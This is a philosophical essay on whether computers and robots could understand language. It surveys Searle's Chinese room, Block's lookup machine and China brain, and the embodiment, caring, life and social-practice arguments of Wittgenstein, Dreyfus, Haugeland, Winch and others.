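The MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), thinks people are misled by the belief that a single self inside the head does all the understanding. They imagine that the ears and brain prepare a sentence and hand it to this self, which grasps it. They find no such self in a computer, so they conclude that nothing there understands. But the self would need another self inside it to do its understanding, and so on. Minsky accepts that we need the idea of a single self in social life, since we could hardly hold anyone responsible without it, but he thinks it is a bad theory of how minds work.

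Saying that a computer can't understand because it has no self sounds much more reasonable than saying it can't understand because all it can do is run millions of intricate processes on huge networks of knowledge. Minsky thinks the second statement is more honest. His criticism of the appeal to a self also applies to the Chinese room, where Searle plays the single self whose understanding is supposed to decide the matter. Still, people may be right that computers can't understand even if their reason is bad.

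Minsky also has a positive theory, and he uses the number three to illustrate it. A child can recognise three things by counting aloud and pointing, by matching them against a standard set of three, or by seeing them as a pair and one more. The child can also think of three as a square with a corner missing, or as the number of bears in the story. These form a network in which no single item is the real meaning of "three", and a child who gets stuck with one method can try another. Minsky agrees that a computer with a single rigid definition for each word would not understand, but he says a person who worked that way wouldn't either.

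Minsky applies this to a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965 to solve algebra word problems. The program used the rough rule that "is" usually means "equals", and had no information connecting "age" or "old" with time. With a couple of hundred such facts and tricks, it sometimes got the right answer. Minsky doesn't claim that it understood the problems, but he asks whether several hundred thousand tricks might capture what several hundred can't.

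In Minsky's networks, meanings depend on one another in circles, which Harnad's dictionary example seems to rule out. Minsky's circles are more promising than the dictionary's because they include things that someone can do, such as counting and matching, but counting requires something to count. Minsky also thinks that our senses and movements shape our ideas from infancy, and that a machine left to build its own networks could become more isolated than any human being. So his theory supports the robot with a body better than it supports the bare robot.

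The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think his argument exploits our ignorance about how understanding works. They imagine someone who waves a magnet to test the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. He sees no light and decides Maxwell was wrong. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate much too slowly for anyone to see. Pinker says Searle makes a similar mistake by slowing the computations down until they no longer look like understanding.

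The example shows that a theory can be true even if a slow, simple case makes it look silly. But we believe Maxwell's theory because a great deal of other evidence supports it, and nobody has comparable evidence that computation produces understanding. The Churchlands themselves think the room does the wrong kind of computation. They think the brain works by transforming patterns of activity across a network, not by applying rules to symbols. Searle can respond by having the man do the network's sums by hand, which again raises the question of whether the man or the whole system has to understand.

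### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. There are only so many sensible conversations of a limited length, so in principle programmers could list them all in advance. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the next sentence. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had suggested something similar in 1956.) Nobody could build it, because the list would be far too long. But it only has to be possible in principle to support Block's point that some ways of producing good answers involve no intelligence.

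Suppose the machine tells you that the pan's handle is hot and, a little later, that you should use a cloth. Only the list connects the two answers. If a programmer changed the first answer to say the handle is cold, the machine would still recommend the cloth. In a person, the same belief about the pan produces both answers and guides what she does with her hand.

Most functionalists can accept that Block's machine understands nothing, since they care about how a system produces its answers. They can even join Searle in rejecting the Turing test as too focused on behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Georges Rey complains that Searle treats functionalism as a view about input and output alone. Rey describes a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, processes language, and makes decisions using its goals and its representation of the world. Block's machine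 does hardly any of this. We know how well the bare robot talks but not how it produces its answers, so a functionalist should withhold judgment until somebody describes its program.

### The population of China

In 1978, Block also published one of the main objections to functionalism. He imagines giving everyone in China a list of phone numbers. When a person's phone rings, they call everyone on their list. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make the calls follow the same pattern as the firing of neurons in the brain of someone in pain. If pain is just a functional role, then the population of China is in pain even if every person in it feels fine, which many people find impossible to believe.

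Loginov and colleagues describe a case in which the inhabitants of an enormous planet simulate the brain of the philosopher David Hume during a few seconds in which he drank claret and thought about induction (drawing general conclusions from past cases). Each inhabitant does at most one thing a day, so the simulation takes several years. It is hard to believe that the taste of claret ever occurs on the planet. A functionalist might say that it occurs in flashes, whenever the inhabitants exchange information, but Hume's experience was continuous.

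One reply is to accept the strange result, as Chalmers does, and explain why we resist it. Cole does this by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. A neuron would notice chemicals arriving from its neighbours and would release some in response. If you told it that this exchange produced somebody who understood English, it would find the claim absurd, but the claim would be true. Even if his neurons thought only in Chinese, Cole would still understand English and not Chinese. The people making phone calls are in the same position as the neurons, so their opinion of what they jointly produce is weak evidence, and so is ours if we form it by imagining ourselves among them.

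This weakens the objection, but it gives functionalism no positive support, because we know that brains produce minds and don't know that telephone networks do. The philosophers Andy Clark and William Lycan instead accept that a system may lack experience if its functional parts are too large, and say that functionalists should therefore describe the mind in finer detail. That doesn't obviously help against Block, though, because each person in his example stands in for a single neuron.

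Block's example is also about pain, and someone who thinks understanding can be unconscious could say that a population simulating an English speaker's brain understood English but felt nothing. Loginov and colleagues point out that our reaction may depend on how isolated we imagine such a system to be. Suppose the system spent decades explaining Hume's theory to us, answering objections and correcting our misunderstandings. We would be less confident that it lacked consciousness, though this wouldn't prove that it was conscious.

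### Could the man in the room hold any conversation?

Searle assumes that the man in the room could pass an unrestricted Turing test while every symbol remained meaningless to him. Loginov and colleagues argue that he couldn't. They use the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's classification of signs. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a portrait does. An index has a real connection with what it stands for, as "here" and "now" do with the place and time at which someone says them. A symbol, in Peirce's sense, depends on convention.

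Searle's first clues could come from icons. If someone outside the room sends in the Chinese numerals for one, two and three, which have one, two and three strokes, and asks for the next number, Searle will probably guess what is going on. When the rulebook tells him what to write, he will have learnt the Chinese sign for four. Emojis, arrows and poems in the shape of their subject would give him similar clues.

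The rulebook can't contain the answers to questions that involve indices. Someone could put a can of Coca-Cola on Searle's table before the conversation starts, then ask him in Chinese what is in front of him. The people who wrote the rules couldn't have known about the can. People can also ask how long the conversation has lasted or which of two pauses was longer, but Searle has no clock. He could connect the room to cameras and other instruments, but then he would receive the same symbols every time a can appeared and might eventually work out what they meant.

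Conventions also cause problems. Someone may ask how often they have mentioned a certain boy's name, or tell the room to answer only "yes" or "no". Even simple programs can handle such requests, but if Searle handles enough of them, he may start to work out which sign means "yes".

Loginov and colleagues conclude that Searle faces a dilemma. If he allows such exchanges, the man will learn some Chinese and can no longer truthfully say he understands nothing. If he bans them, the room can't hold conversations that ordinary computers can manage, so it is no longer an example of passing an unrestricted test without understanding.

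Searle can answer by changing the form in which messages reach the man. Computers store characters, pictures and times as numbers. If the man receives only long strings of ones and zeros, the numeral for three no longer has three strokes, and a clock reading looks like any other string. He can subtract one string from another without knowing that he is measuring a pause. When Loginov's group interviewed Searle in 2015, he repeated that the man inside a robot gets only more symbols. The group replies that with enough repetition the man would begin to see patterns. Perhaps he would, as codebreakers do, but he would be relying on what he already knew about cans and clocks, so his understanding would not come from the program.

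They also construct a version of the room for large language models. Developers train these models mainly by having them predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. Critics who call the models "stochastic parrots" say this teaches them which words tend to go together but not what the words mean. In the "Chinese Token-Training Room", a man who knows no Chinese sees a string of Chinese tokens, guesses the next one, and finds out which it was. Nobody shows him a picture or explains a word. After an enormous number of rounds, he can write long replies in Chinese, summarise stories and explain poems. He has no rulebook, because the training has turned the rules into habits. A critic will say he still doesn't understand Chinese.

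Loginov and colleagues answer with the same dilemma. A man who receives only tokens probably couldn't keep up an unrestricted conversation. If his training also links the tokens with things he sees, the passing of time and other people's reactions, it is no longer obvious that he understands nothing. They add that researchers have found structured representations inside language models, so critics can't assume that a system trained to predict contains only word patterns.

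The first part of this dilemma is a guess about how much someone can learn from text alone, and it looks riskier as language models get better at conversation. In the new room, training changes the man's own habits, so he might learn something. Critics could also return to Searle's original method and have the man work out a finished model's calculations with a pencil, which would not give him those habits.

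The six philosophers claim only that neither room shows that computation is insufficient for understanding. They do not claim that computation is sufficient, or that language models understand. They think skill in unrestricted conversation is relevant evidence. But a machine may do well on a test without having the ability we are looking for, so they think we also need to examine how it works.

### What functionalists can say about the five robots

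For a functionalist, whether the bare robot understands depends on its program. If it looks up its answers in a list, it doesn't understand. If its program has the right organisation, a defender of strong AI will say that it does, even though it has no limbs or senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one theory on which the robot's states can get their meaning from their connections with one another, so that a state is about kiwis because of its links to the states for "bird" and "flightless". Functionalists like Rey, who think that meaning also depends on causal connections with the world, have reason to attribute understanding only to a robot with a body. They would then have to give up strong AI in Searle's sense, but they can still say that it doesn't matter what the robot is made of.

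Functionalists can disagree about whether the robot with drives understands anything that the robot with a body doesn't. Perhaps nobody fully grasps "hot" unless heat makes them pull away. If so, the robot with a body lacks a piece of organisation, which engineers can supply by programming it to pull its hand back from heat.

The robot raised among people got much of its organisation from its teachers. Teaching may be the only practical way to produce a robot that understands, because nobody knows how to write down everything a child learns in twenty years. But if a programmer could write it all down, the resulting robot would understand just as much. The copied robot likewise has the original's organisation without having had any of the lessons. The philosopher Fred Dretske would object that mental states need the right history, such as a history of learning. A functionalist who considers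 only the current roles of mental states has to say that the copy understands "hot" as well as the original does, even though nobody taught it the word.

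## The case that understanding needs instinct and a living body

Near the end of his life, Wittgenstein proposed regarding a human being as an animal, "a primitive being to which one grants instinct but not ratiocination", or reasoning (*On Certainty*, remark 475, quoted in Moyal-Sharrock's *Wittgenstein's Razor*, 2013). This creature flinches, grabs things and looks for food without working anything out. It is almost the reverse of the bare robot, which works everything out but has no instincts.

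Wittgenstein thought that a creature with instinct but no reasoning could have a primitive means of communication, because language did not emerge from reasoning. Similarly, he pointed out that children learn to fetch books and sit in armchairs long before they can ask whether books and armchairs exist. A child drinks milk without first checking that milk exists, just as a cat chases a mouse without checking that mice exist. Moyal-Sharrock thinks the same is true of adults, and that action underlies all our thinking.

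If this is right, a robot that only computes has an ability that people acquire last, without the instincts they start with. But the remark is about human beings, so it doesn't show that every speaker must start with instinct. Showing that would require an account of what instinct contributes to the meaning of a word.

### From crying to "it hurts"

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm tried to make this case in a 1982 paper, where he claimed that language is grafted onto reactions of the kind we share with animals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he spent much of his career defending Wittgenstein's ideas and also argued against the view that human beings are mechanisms.

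The best example is the word "pain", which Wittgenstein discusses in the *Philosophical Investigations*. Suppose a child falls over and cries. Her father picks her up, asks where it hurts and blows on her knee. After a few falls she says "ow", then "it hurts", and eventually "my knee hurts, but less than yesterday". Wittgenstein suggests that the words take the place of the crying. The child isn't describing something she found by looking inside herself, and she needs no more evidence to say "it hurts" than she did to cry. This also explains how she could learn the word, even though nobody else can feel her pain and tell her what to call it.

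A robot that only computes can also say "it hurts", but it has never cried, so there is no cry for the words to replace. It says them because its program produces that output in certain circumstances.

In another remark that Moyal-Sharrock quotes, Wittgenstein says that being sure someone is in pain is a natural, instinctive way of behaving towards other people, and that our language extends this behaviour. The father picks up his daughter without first reasoning that wet faces often go with injuries and that she is therefore probably in pain. The robot has only this inference to go on, so it lacks the natural basis for talking about other people's pain as well as its own.

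One reply is that this only tells us how people learn the word. Perhaps crying helps them learn it as armbands help people learn to swim, without being part of what is learnt, and a robot could come to understand the word in another way. Malcolm's supporters can answer that the reactions continue after we have learnt to speak. Someone who says her back is agony also sits down carefully and takes a pill. If she said it while lifting furniture with no sign of discomfort, we would wonder what she meant.

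Moyal-Sharrock cites a distinction by the philosopher Lars Hertzberg. When Wittgenstein calls a reaction "primitive", he may be talking about its place in a human life or its place in the practice of using a word. If only its place in a life matters, the copied robot lacks something understanding requires, because it never fell over and cried. If its place in the practice matters, the copy is no worse off than the original, because it winces just as readily. The bare robot has neither the history nor the reaction, so it falls short on both readings.

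Other followers of Wittgenstein think Malcolm made too much of instinct. In *Language as Emerging from Instinctive Behaviour*, taken from a letter to Malcolm, Rhees (1997) warns against treating instinctive reactions as the foundations of language. Knott (2002) draws on Rhees in *An instinct for meaning* and denies that Wittgenstein had any theory of how concepts form out of instinct. If they are right, a remark like number 475 reminds us of something about our own lives, and we would be wrong to use it as a premise about what every possible speaker must have.

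Pain is also the easiest case for Malcolm, because people cry out in pain by instinct and can learn to use words instead. There is no such cry for "seventeen" to replace, but he thinks instinct underlies the use of number words too. When a customer asks for ten apples, the greengrocer counts them out. He doesn't check that they are apples or that he is counting, and if he did, he would have to check those checks too. Malcolm compares this way of acting to a squirrel gathering nuts, and he denies that words like "knows", "believes" or even "is certain" describe it correctly.

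The fact that people act without doubt does little to show that the robot can't understand, because the robot, like a supermarket till, also counts apples without checking that it is counting. If instinct contributed only this absence of doubt, the robot would have plenty of it. But in the example of pain, something is already going well or badly for the child before she has a word for it, and the robot has nothing of that sort.

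A post on the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons (2021) disputes Malcolm's claim that our basic certainties are only ways of acting, not things we know. It argues that although it would be bizarre for a fully dressed man to announce that he knows he is wearing clothes, it doesn't follow that he doesn't know it. If basic certainties are things we know, a programmer could try to write them down for the robot, but if Malcolm is right, a list of facts would leave them out.

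### Dreyfus on the body and its needs

Dreyfus makes a different objection, that a machine with a long enough list of facts couldn't find the one it needed. In *What Computers Can't Do*, first published in 1972, he borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A gambler usually considers a horse's age, its past races, the jockey and the competition. But today she reads in the obituary column that the jockey's mother died yesterday, and she bets on another horse.

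A computer used to predict horse races might contain the fact that people often do less than their best after a death in the family. But nobody would have labelled this fact as useful for horse races, because it could be useful for almost anything. The computer could look up everything about the jockey, but then it would also have to consider facts like his second cousin's election as dogcatcher. It will never finish if it examines every fact that might matter, but if it ignores whole classes of facts to save time, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

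Dreyfus says the gambler doesn't have this problem because she doesn't search. She wants to pick the winner and knows what it is to strain for something and fail, so the death strikes her as a threat as soon as she reads about it. In another of Taylor's examples, a man who finds himself among thugs sees menace in the bulge in someone's pocket. His fear for his life is part of how he sees the pocket, so he doesn't first notice a neutral bulge and then work out its importance.

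The body plays a similar role in perception. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, the first sip is disorienting. It tastes of neither water nor milk until you realise what it is, and only then can you tell whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus takes this to show that we identify things through a bodily readiness for something fairly indefinite, which gives their features meaning, rather than by adding up those features.

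An engineer could respond by giving the computer a list of goals and a number for how important each one is, but Dreyfus thinks human needs work differently. A restless person may not know what she needs until she finds something that satisfies her. A man who falls in love didn't need that woman beforehand, but he does afterwards, and it seems to him that he had lacked her all along. Needs also guide our attention all the time, whereas a computer has to check its list of goals at set points in the program.

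Some of Dreyfus's claims have proved wrong. He thought further progress in turning speech into text was unlikely, but ordinary phones now do it. He mainly criticized software that applied explicit rules to separately stored facts. Today's neural networks learn from huge numbers of examples which features matter together, without anyone labelling the facts. So it seems a machine can often pick out what is relevant to people without having a body or needs of its own.

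But the bare robot would be a problem for Dreyfus's argument even if computers had never improved. It talks as well as a competent adult, so it would mention that the jockey's mother had died. If Dreyfus were right that recognising such a fact as relevant to the bet takes a body with needs, nobody could build the bare robot, but that wouldn't show whether it would understand anything if it existed. Showing that it wouldn't requires a further argument, perhaps that nothing is relevant to the robot itself because it doesn't mind losing.

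### Haugeland's complaint that computers don't care

The American philosopher John Haugeland, whom Dreyfus inspired, put this more bluntly, saying that computers don't give a damn. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, Haugeland held that a computer has no sense of self, so nothing that happens can enlarge or diminish it. He thought some stories make sense only to those whose sense of self can be hurt. For example, a man waves back at a stranger, realises that she was waving at someone behind him, and pretends to be smoothing his hair. The pretence makes sense only if you see that he is embarrassed. Haugeland thought even a translator has to understand the embarrassment to translate such a story properly.

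The robot will say that the man was embarrassed, but it may not mean anything by this. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland distinguishes original intentionality from derivative intentionality, which comes from somewhere else. A shopping list is about milk only because the person who wrote it was thinking about milk, so its intentionality is derivative. If the robot's intentionality is only derivative too, its sentences are about embarrassment in the same way that the list is about milk.

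Haugeland then asks what original intentionality requires, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. To be about something, a thought must be able to get that thing right or wrong, and which it does must depend on the thing itself.
2. For there to be such a difference, somebody has to be committed to getting it right.
3. Being committed means caring when things don't fit, and being willing to change.
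4. Computational machines are incapable of this.

Haugeland illustrates the middle steps with a scientist whose experiment contradicts her prediction. If she didn't care about the conflict, she couldn't be a scientist, however many facts she had memorised. Usually she will look for a mistake and find one. But sometimes nothing she tries resolves the conflict, and then she has to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. He thinks original intentionality of the human kind requires this deeper responsibility too, at least sometimes and in some people.

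The last step is the weakest. A program can detect a conflict between a prediction and a measurement, and it can discard a theory that keeps failing. Haugeland replies that a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program, whereas people can decide whether to do what they are told. Someone might say that a conscript who refuses to shoot prisoners is also just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this suggestion "absurd, and even vile", but doesn't say why it is false.

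*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* offers a useful test for arguments about what thinking requires. Anyone who proposes a criterion for thinking has to apply it to people as well as machines, and should drop it if it implies that people don't think, or that we can't tell whether they do. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that processes in the conscript's brain had determined in advance what he would do. We might argue about whether he deserved praise, but we wouldn't conclude that he hadn't understood the order. So Haugeland needs more than the fact that a program controls the robot to show that it doesn't care.

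Some people also seem to understand things without caring about them. Someone with severe depression may not care about anything, including whether she burns herself, but if you tell her the pan is hot, she knows what you mean. Haugeland could say that she used to care, that she still can, or that her misery is itself a way of caring. These are reasonable answers, but they weaken the requirement. To understand, something would need only the capacity to care, and perhaps to have used it at some point, though the bare robot still doesn't meet this requirement.

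Although Haugeland thinks computers understand nothing, he rejects the Chinese room argument. Like supporters of the systems reply, he thinks the man's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. So one can think the robot doesn't understand because it doesn't care about anything, and still reject Searle's explanation.

*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his idea to large language models and treats caring as a precondition for understanding. It contrasts this view with "additive" theories, on which a language model could presumably already have part of the understanding we have, and engineers could add caring later. But if words mean something to us only because we care, a language model may not yet have any understanding to add caring to.

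### Friedland's two kinds of chess

The robot in Friedland's 2005 article is digital and has no emotions or moods. Unlike the bare robot, it can have social contact, because Friedland considers versions that learn by trial and error from the people they talk to. He claims that it could never develop aesthetic sensibility, and that we can know this a priori, without waiting to see what engineers build.

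Friedland's example is chess, which he thinks comes in two forms. Computational chess consists of the rules, the goal and the calculation of possible moves. In 1997, IBM's chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, reportedly by considering two hundred million moves a second. Friedland says that even a gifted human can think only six or seven moves ahead. But people also play what he calls sportive chess, which involves nerve and bluff. A player may castle early because she is worried, or attack because her opponent looks worried. The computer can castle early too, but for it the move is neither timid nor bold. Kasparov often said that great players need audacity, and Friedland points out that audacity is useless against an opponent that can't recognise it.

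Friedland thinks aesthetic judgment also depends on our feelings. Looking through a photograph album, you might say that a boy is obviously a Kennedy, even though the Kennedys have no single feature in common. You see the resemblance at once, without comparing him with each of them. Wittgenstein wrote that words have faces too, and Friedland thinks we recognise a writer's style or a joke similarly. He thinks we can do this because we project feelings onto what we see, whereas a machine without feelings has to compare features one by one and correct its mistakes afterwards, so it will always lag behind us.

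Friedland gives a similar explanation of how we tell what people are doing with their words. At a funeral, "we mourn our brother" expresses grief rather than giving information, though the same words in a prayer at the grave might inform someone. He thinks we hear the difference because we can sympathise with the speaker, and that a computer without emotions couldn't.

But chess supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. The computer calculated the kind of moves that people find partly by feel, and it won. It is hard to see how we could know in advance that calculation won't also work for faces, jokes and funerals. Friedland himself says that if a computer could imitate men and women as well as people live those roles, artificial intelligence would be "incontestably real". We are assuming that the bare robot can do this. So his argument depends on a prediction about what machines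 will fail to do, and we can't use it to judge a machine that succeeds.

He also has to show that a digital system can't have an affective life. He considers the theory that emotions are only a series of satisfied and frustrated desires, which a computer might be able to reproduce. He replies that we can feel the seriousness of a tune without wanting anything. That may be true, but it rules out only one theory of how a machine could come to have emotions.

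I think the distinction between the two kinds of chess is more convincing than the argument Friedland builds on it. Two players can make the same moves although only one is taking a risk. Similarly, the robot and a parent can both say "careful, that's hot" although only the parent is worried. But a difference in feeling isn't necessarily a difference in understanding. We might say that the computer doesn't know what a bold move is, or that it knows but isn't bold.

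### The argument from life

Every creature we know of that can care about something is alive, and some people think this is no coincidence. In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as systems that produce themselves. A cell uses nutrients to build a membrane, the membrane holds the cell's chemicals together, and those chemicals carry out the reactions that build the membrane. If the process stops, the cell falls apart. A robot's casing also holds its parts together, but the parts didn't make the casing, and the robot can sit unused for a year without harm.

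Varela thought that this gives even a bacterium a very simple point of view. Sugar is just a molecule until an organism needs it to survive, and then it is food. The bacterium swims towards it. This is an attractive answer to the symbol grounding problem because, although the bacterium has no symbols, the sugar matters to its survival whether or not anybody interprets it that way.

A bacterium produces itself but doesn't know what "sugar" means, so self-production isn't enough for understanding. It isn't clear that self-production is necessary, either. A patient on a ventilator and a dialysis machine depends on engineers for much of what keeps her alive, and she may understand her doctor perfectly well. Varela's supporters can point out that her cells are still maintaining themselves, but they need to explain what that has to do with her grasp of English.

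The British neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a brain's most basic task is to keep its body alive, which it does partly by predicting and controlling things like heartbeat and blood chemistry. He thinks emotions and the feeling of being a self arise from this process, which may mean that only living things can be conscious. If so, a machine that copied the brain's information processing but had no metabolism would not be conscious. Seth's theory is about consciousness, so it counts against the robot's ability to understand only if understanding requires consciousness.

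*Bachelor Machines* (2021) presents a different argument, based on evolution. Living things copy their genes with errors, the environment selects among the results, and this process has produced understanding, among other things. Computers don't reproduce, so they can't vary in this way. The essay concludes that we could say a computer understands only if computers could reproduce with errors.

One difficulty is that many people never have children, and they understand things as well as their parents did. One possible reply is that the lineage has to reproduce, not the individual. But then a person's understanding depends on what happened to her distant ancestors. If a freak accident produced an exact duplicate of her with no ancestors, the duplicate would feel hunger and pull its hand away from a hot pan. It seems odd to say it doesn't know what "hot" means because it isn't descended from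 anything.

Programmers can also write software that copies itself with random changes. *Bachelor Machines* replies that such software needs a higher-level program to control the changes, whereas nobody directs evolution. The difference is real, but it isn't clear why it should matter, since dogs still feel pain even though breeders direct their evolution.

The essay makes a better point about our concepts of mind. We learnt to talk about minds from creatures that suffer and enjoy things, and the essay claims that we can't imagine a mind unaffected by the needs of life. It suggests that if machines evolved thoughts of their own, we wouldn't recognise them as thoughts. But this argument is about our ability to recognise a mind, and a machine could have one that we failed to recognise.

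### Giving the robot drives

Most of these arguments allow that a different sort of robot might understand. Dreyfus sees no reason in principle why someone couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, as long as its components were sufficiently like ours, but he doubts it can be done with a digital computer. Epoché Magazine (2023) more optimistically suggests that, with enough time, we might make computers care. The robot with drives is meant to test this, but there are different ways to give a robot a drive, and they don't all add the same thing.

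One way to teach a robot to stop touching hot pans is to train it with rewards. The robot tries different movements, and a program scores each one, giving, for example, plus one for lifting the pan with a cloth and minus ten for grabbing the metal. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers in the robot's network to make high-scoring movements more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After thousands of attempts, the robot reliably uses the cloth. This method, called reinforcement learning, produces behaviour that looks a lot like avoiding pain.

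But a score of minus ten isn't bad for the robot in the way a burn is bad for a child. If an engineer reversed the signs, the same algorithm would train the robot to grab hot metal, and nothing would have gone wrong for the robot. A child who enjoyed burns would still be injured. Rewards also often stop when training does, and the robot then goes on using the cloth without receiving a score. Our case may be similar, since evolution had also finished shaping each person's instincts before that person was born. But evolution left us with hunger and pain, and a score might leave the robot with only a habit.

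In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots something like a need. They point out that people usually define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. Living things have a goal of their own, which is to keep conditions such as temperature and energy within the limits they need to survive. Biologists call this homeostasis. Man and Damasio suggest building robots that regulate their own condition, using soft materials that can tear and sensors that register pressure and damage. Such a robot would have to respond to many events that wouldn't harm a rigid steel one. They think these machines might develop something equivalent to feelings, and might then care about what they do.

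If we reversed the signs in this robot's program, it would damage itself and eventually stop working. So some things are good or bad for the robot however somebody sets up its scores. This answers part of the objection to rewards. But running a car without oil also wrecks its engine, and nobody thinks the damage matters to the car.

People disagree about whether a drive of this kind is real or only a model of a drive. Those who think it is only a model can point to the man in Searle's Chinese room, who could follow the robot's rules about energy without feeling hungry. Haugeland could add that the robot never took on the goal of looking after itself, because its engineers chose that goal for it. Followers of Varela will say that even a soft robot is only protecting a body that somebody else made, whereas an animal's needs come from making itself.

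Functionalists will say that a drive engineers build into a robot is real if it plays the whole role that drives play in us. They can also reply that people don't choose their drives either. Hunger comes from our genes, so if a real drive had to be chosen, people wouldn't have any.

The same program could run on a desktop computer, connected to a simulated kitchen with a simulated battery, or control a physical robot in a real kitchen. On the desktop, the program looks for a simulated charger when the battery number falls. This only models energy regulation, since no battery is running down. The robot has a real battery and will stop if it doesn't recharge. So I think it is wrong to say that whatever a program does in a robot must be mere simulation. The robot does regulate its own condition, although that doesn't show that it feels anything.

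This counts against strong AI as Searle defined it, because the two cases have the same program but only one has a need. Someone who thinks that understanding "hot" takes real needs must therefore say that no program is enough, and can say so without the Chinese room argument. But they have no reason yet to deny that a machine could understand the word. Those who require feelings will want to know whether running low is ever unpleasant for the robot. Those who require a living body would face a harder case if engineers built a machine that grew and repaired its own body, because they would have to decide whether it was alive. They could accept that it was and still deny that the bare robot understands.

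## The case that understanding needs a shared social life

Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein think a robot would need other people to understand what it says. Having something at stake in the kitchen, such as a battery to keep charged, isn't enough, because a stray cat has something at stake there too and can't tell you that a curry is hot. On this view, words mean what they do because people use them together, teach them to newcomers and object when somebody uses them wrongly. A robot that only computes has had no part in this, so its sentences may mean something to us without meaning anything to it.

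### Winch on word statistics

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), a book that isn't about computers, the British philosopher Peter Winch argued that someone could know the statistical probabilities of all the words in Chinese without understanding Chinese, perhaps without even realising that the words belonged to a language. He was arguing against the sociologist Max Weber, who wanted researchers to check their interpretations of what people do against statistics.

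Suppose a clerk has records of millions of Chinese conversations. She knows that neighbours often begin with the same four characters, and that the reply is usually the same two. The four characters mean "Have you eaten?", which is a traditional greeting. The clerk can predict the reply, but she doesn't know that the neighbours are greeting each other. If a man answered by describing his lunch in detail, she would notice that his reply was unusual, but not that he had mistaken a greeting for a real question.

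Winch thinks that understanding means grasping the point of what people say and do, and that more statistics won't provide that grasp. If the clerk guesses that the four characters are a threat, the numbers may give her reason to think she is wrong, but she will still need a better interpretation. To find one, she has to know how neighbours use greetings.

The example shows that knowing how often words occur isn't the same as understanding them. It tells us less about the bare robot, which can explain the greeting and see what is funny about the lunch. A functionalist will say the clerk has too little information, organised in the wrong way. Winch therefore needs a reason to think that nothing could grasp a meaning without a society, and he takes one from Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, finds Winch's claims about understanding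 individuals persuasive but thinks none of his claims about society is well established. The argument about rules begins with an individual's mistakes and ends with a society's customs, so it could fail where it brings in society.

### The pupil who writes 1,004

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to continue series of numbers. The pupil does well in exercises up to 1,000. The teacher then tells him to keep adding two past 1,000, and he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil is puzzled, because he thinks he has gone on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understands "add two" as the rest of us would understand "add two up to 1,000, four up to 2,000, six up to 3,000, and so on".

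The teacher can't settle the matter by pointing to the earlier examples, because they fit the pupil's rule as well. Any finite list of numbers fits infinitely many rules. The formula 2*n* gives 2, 4, 6 and then 8. The formula 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) also begins 2, 4, 6, because one of the brackets is zero each time, but its next number is 14. Multiplying the brackets by a suitable number can make the fourth term anything you like. With five hundred brackets, the formula agrees with the even numbers up to 1,000 and differs from them after that.

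So the pupil can produce a rule that fits whatever he writes. If fitting some rule were enough to make an answer right, every answer would be right. The teacher can explain that she meant him to do the same thing every time, but he thought he was doing that. He can take each new explanation in an unexpected way too. A formula in his head wouldn't help either, because he would still have to apply it.

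The American philosopher Saul Kripke, whose *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) made the problem famous, objects to the theory that what someone means by "add two" depends on how she is disposed to continue. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so what she will write doesn't settle what she ought to write. If she regularly forgets to carry the one when she is tired, the theory implies that she means something other than addition and gets it right.

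Wittgenstein concludes that we must be able to grasp a rule without adding a further interpretation. People can follow signposts because there is a custom of following them. He also says that thinking you are following a rule isn't the same as following it, since otherwise whatever seemed right to you would be right. According to Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein’s Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, 1,002 isn't the right answer when adding two to 1,000 merely because most people write it. The answer also has to belong to a wider practice of counting, which has a purpose we can recognise and in which people accept correction. For example, a grocer who has 1,000 eggs, adds two and records 1,004 will promise customers eggs he doesn't have.

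One objection is that adding more people doesn't solve the problem. A community, like a single person, has given only finitely many answers, and these fit endlessly many rules. If agreement alone made an answer right, a whole community could never be wrong, but communities sometimes are. After Julius Caesar's death, the Roman priests who were supposed to add a leap day every fourth year added one every third year, probably because they counted the leap years at both ends of each interval. The priests agreed with one another, but their calendar drifted away from the seasons it was meant to track, and Augustus later skipped several leap years to correct it. This favours Raleigh's reading, on which the purpose of a practice matters as well as agreement, but it also suggests that something other than people can show that a rule has been misapplied.

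### Fitting a rule and following one

Winch says that someone is following a rule only if it makes sense to distinguish between a right and a wrong way of doing what she does. She doesn't have to be able to state the rule. He contrasts her with a trained dog. Training explains both why the dog responds to a command and why a person continues a number series past 100. But the dog has only been conditioned to respond, whereas the person knows the right way to go on because of what she has learnt.

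The bare robot will write 1,002 after 1,000, which accords with the rule. A falling stone also moves in accordance with a mathematical rule, but it isn't following that rule. The robot seems different because it can malfunction, for example by writing 1,004, whereas a stone can't fall incorrectly. But the robot's parts obey the laws of physics just as strictly when a wire has come loose, so we can't tell from those laws which of its outputs are mistakes.

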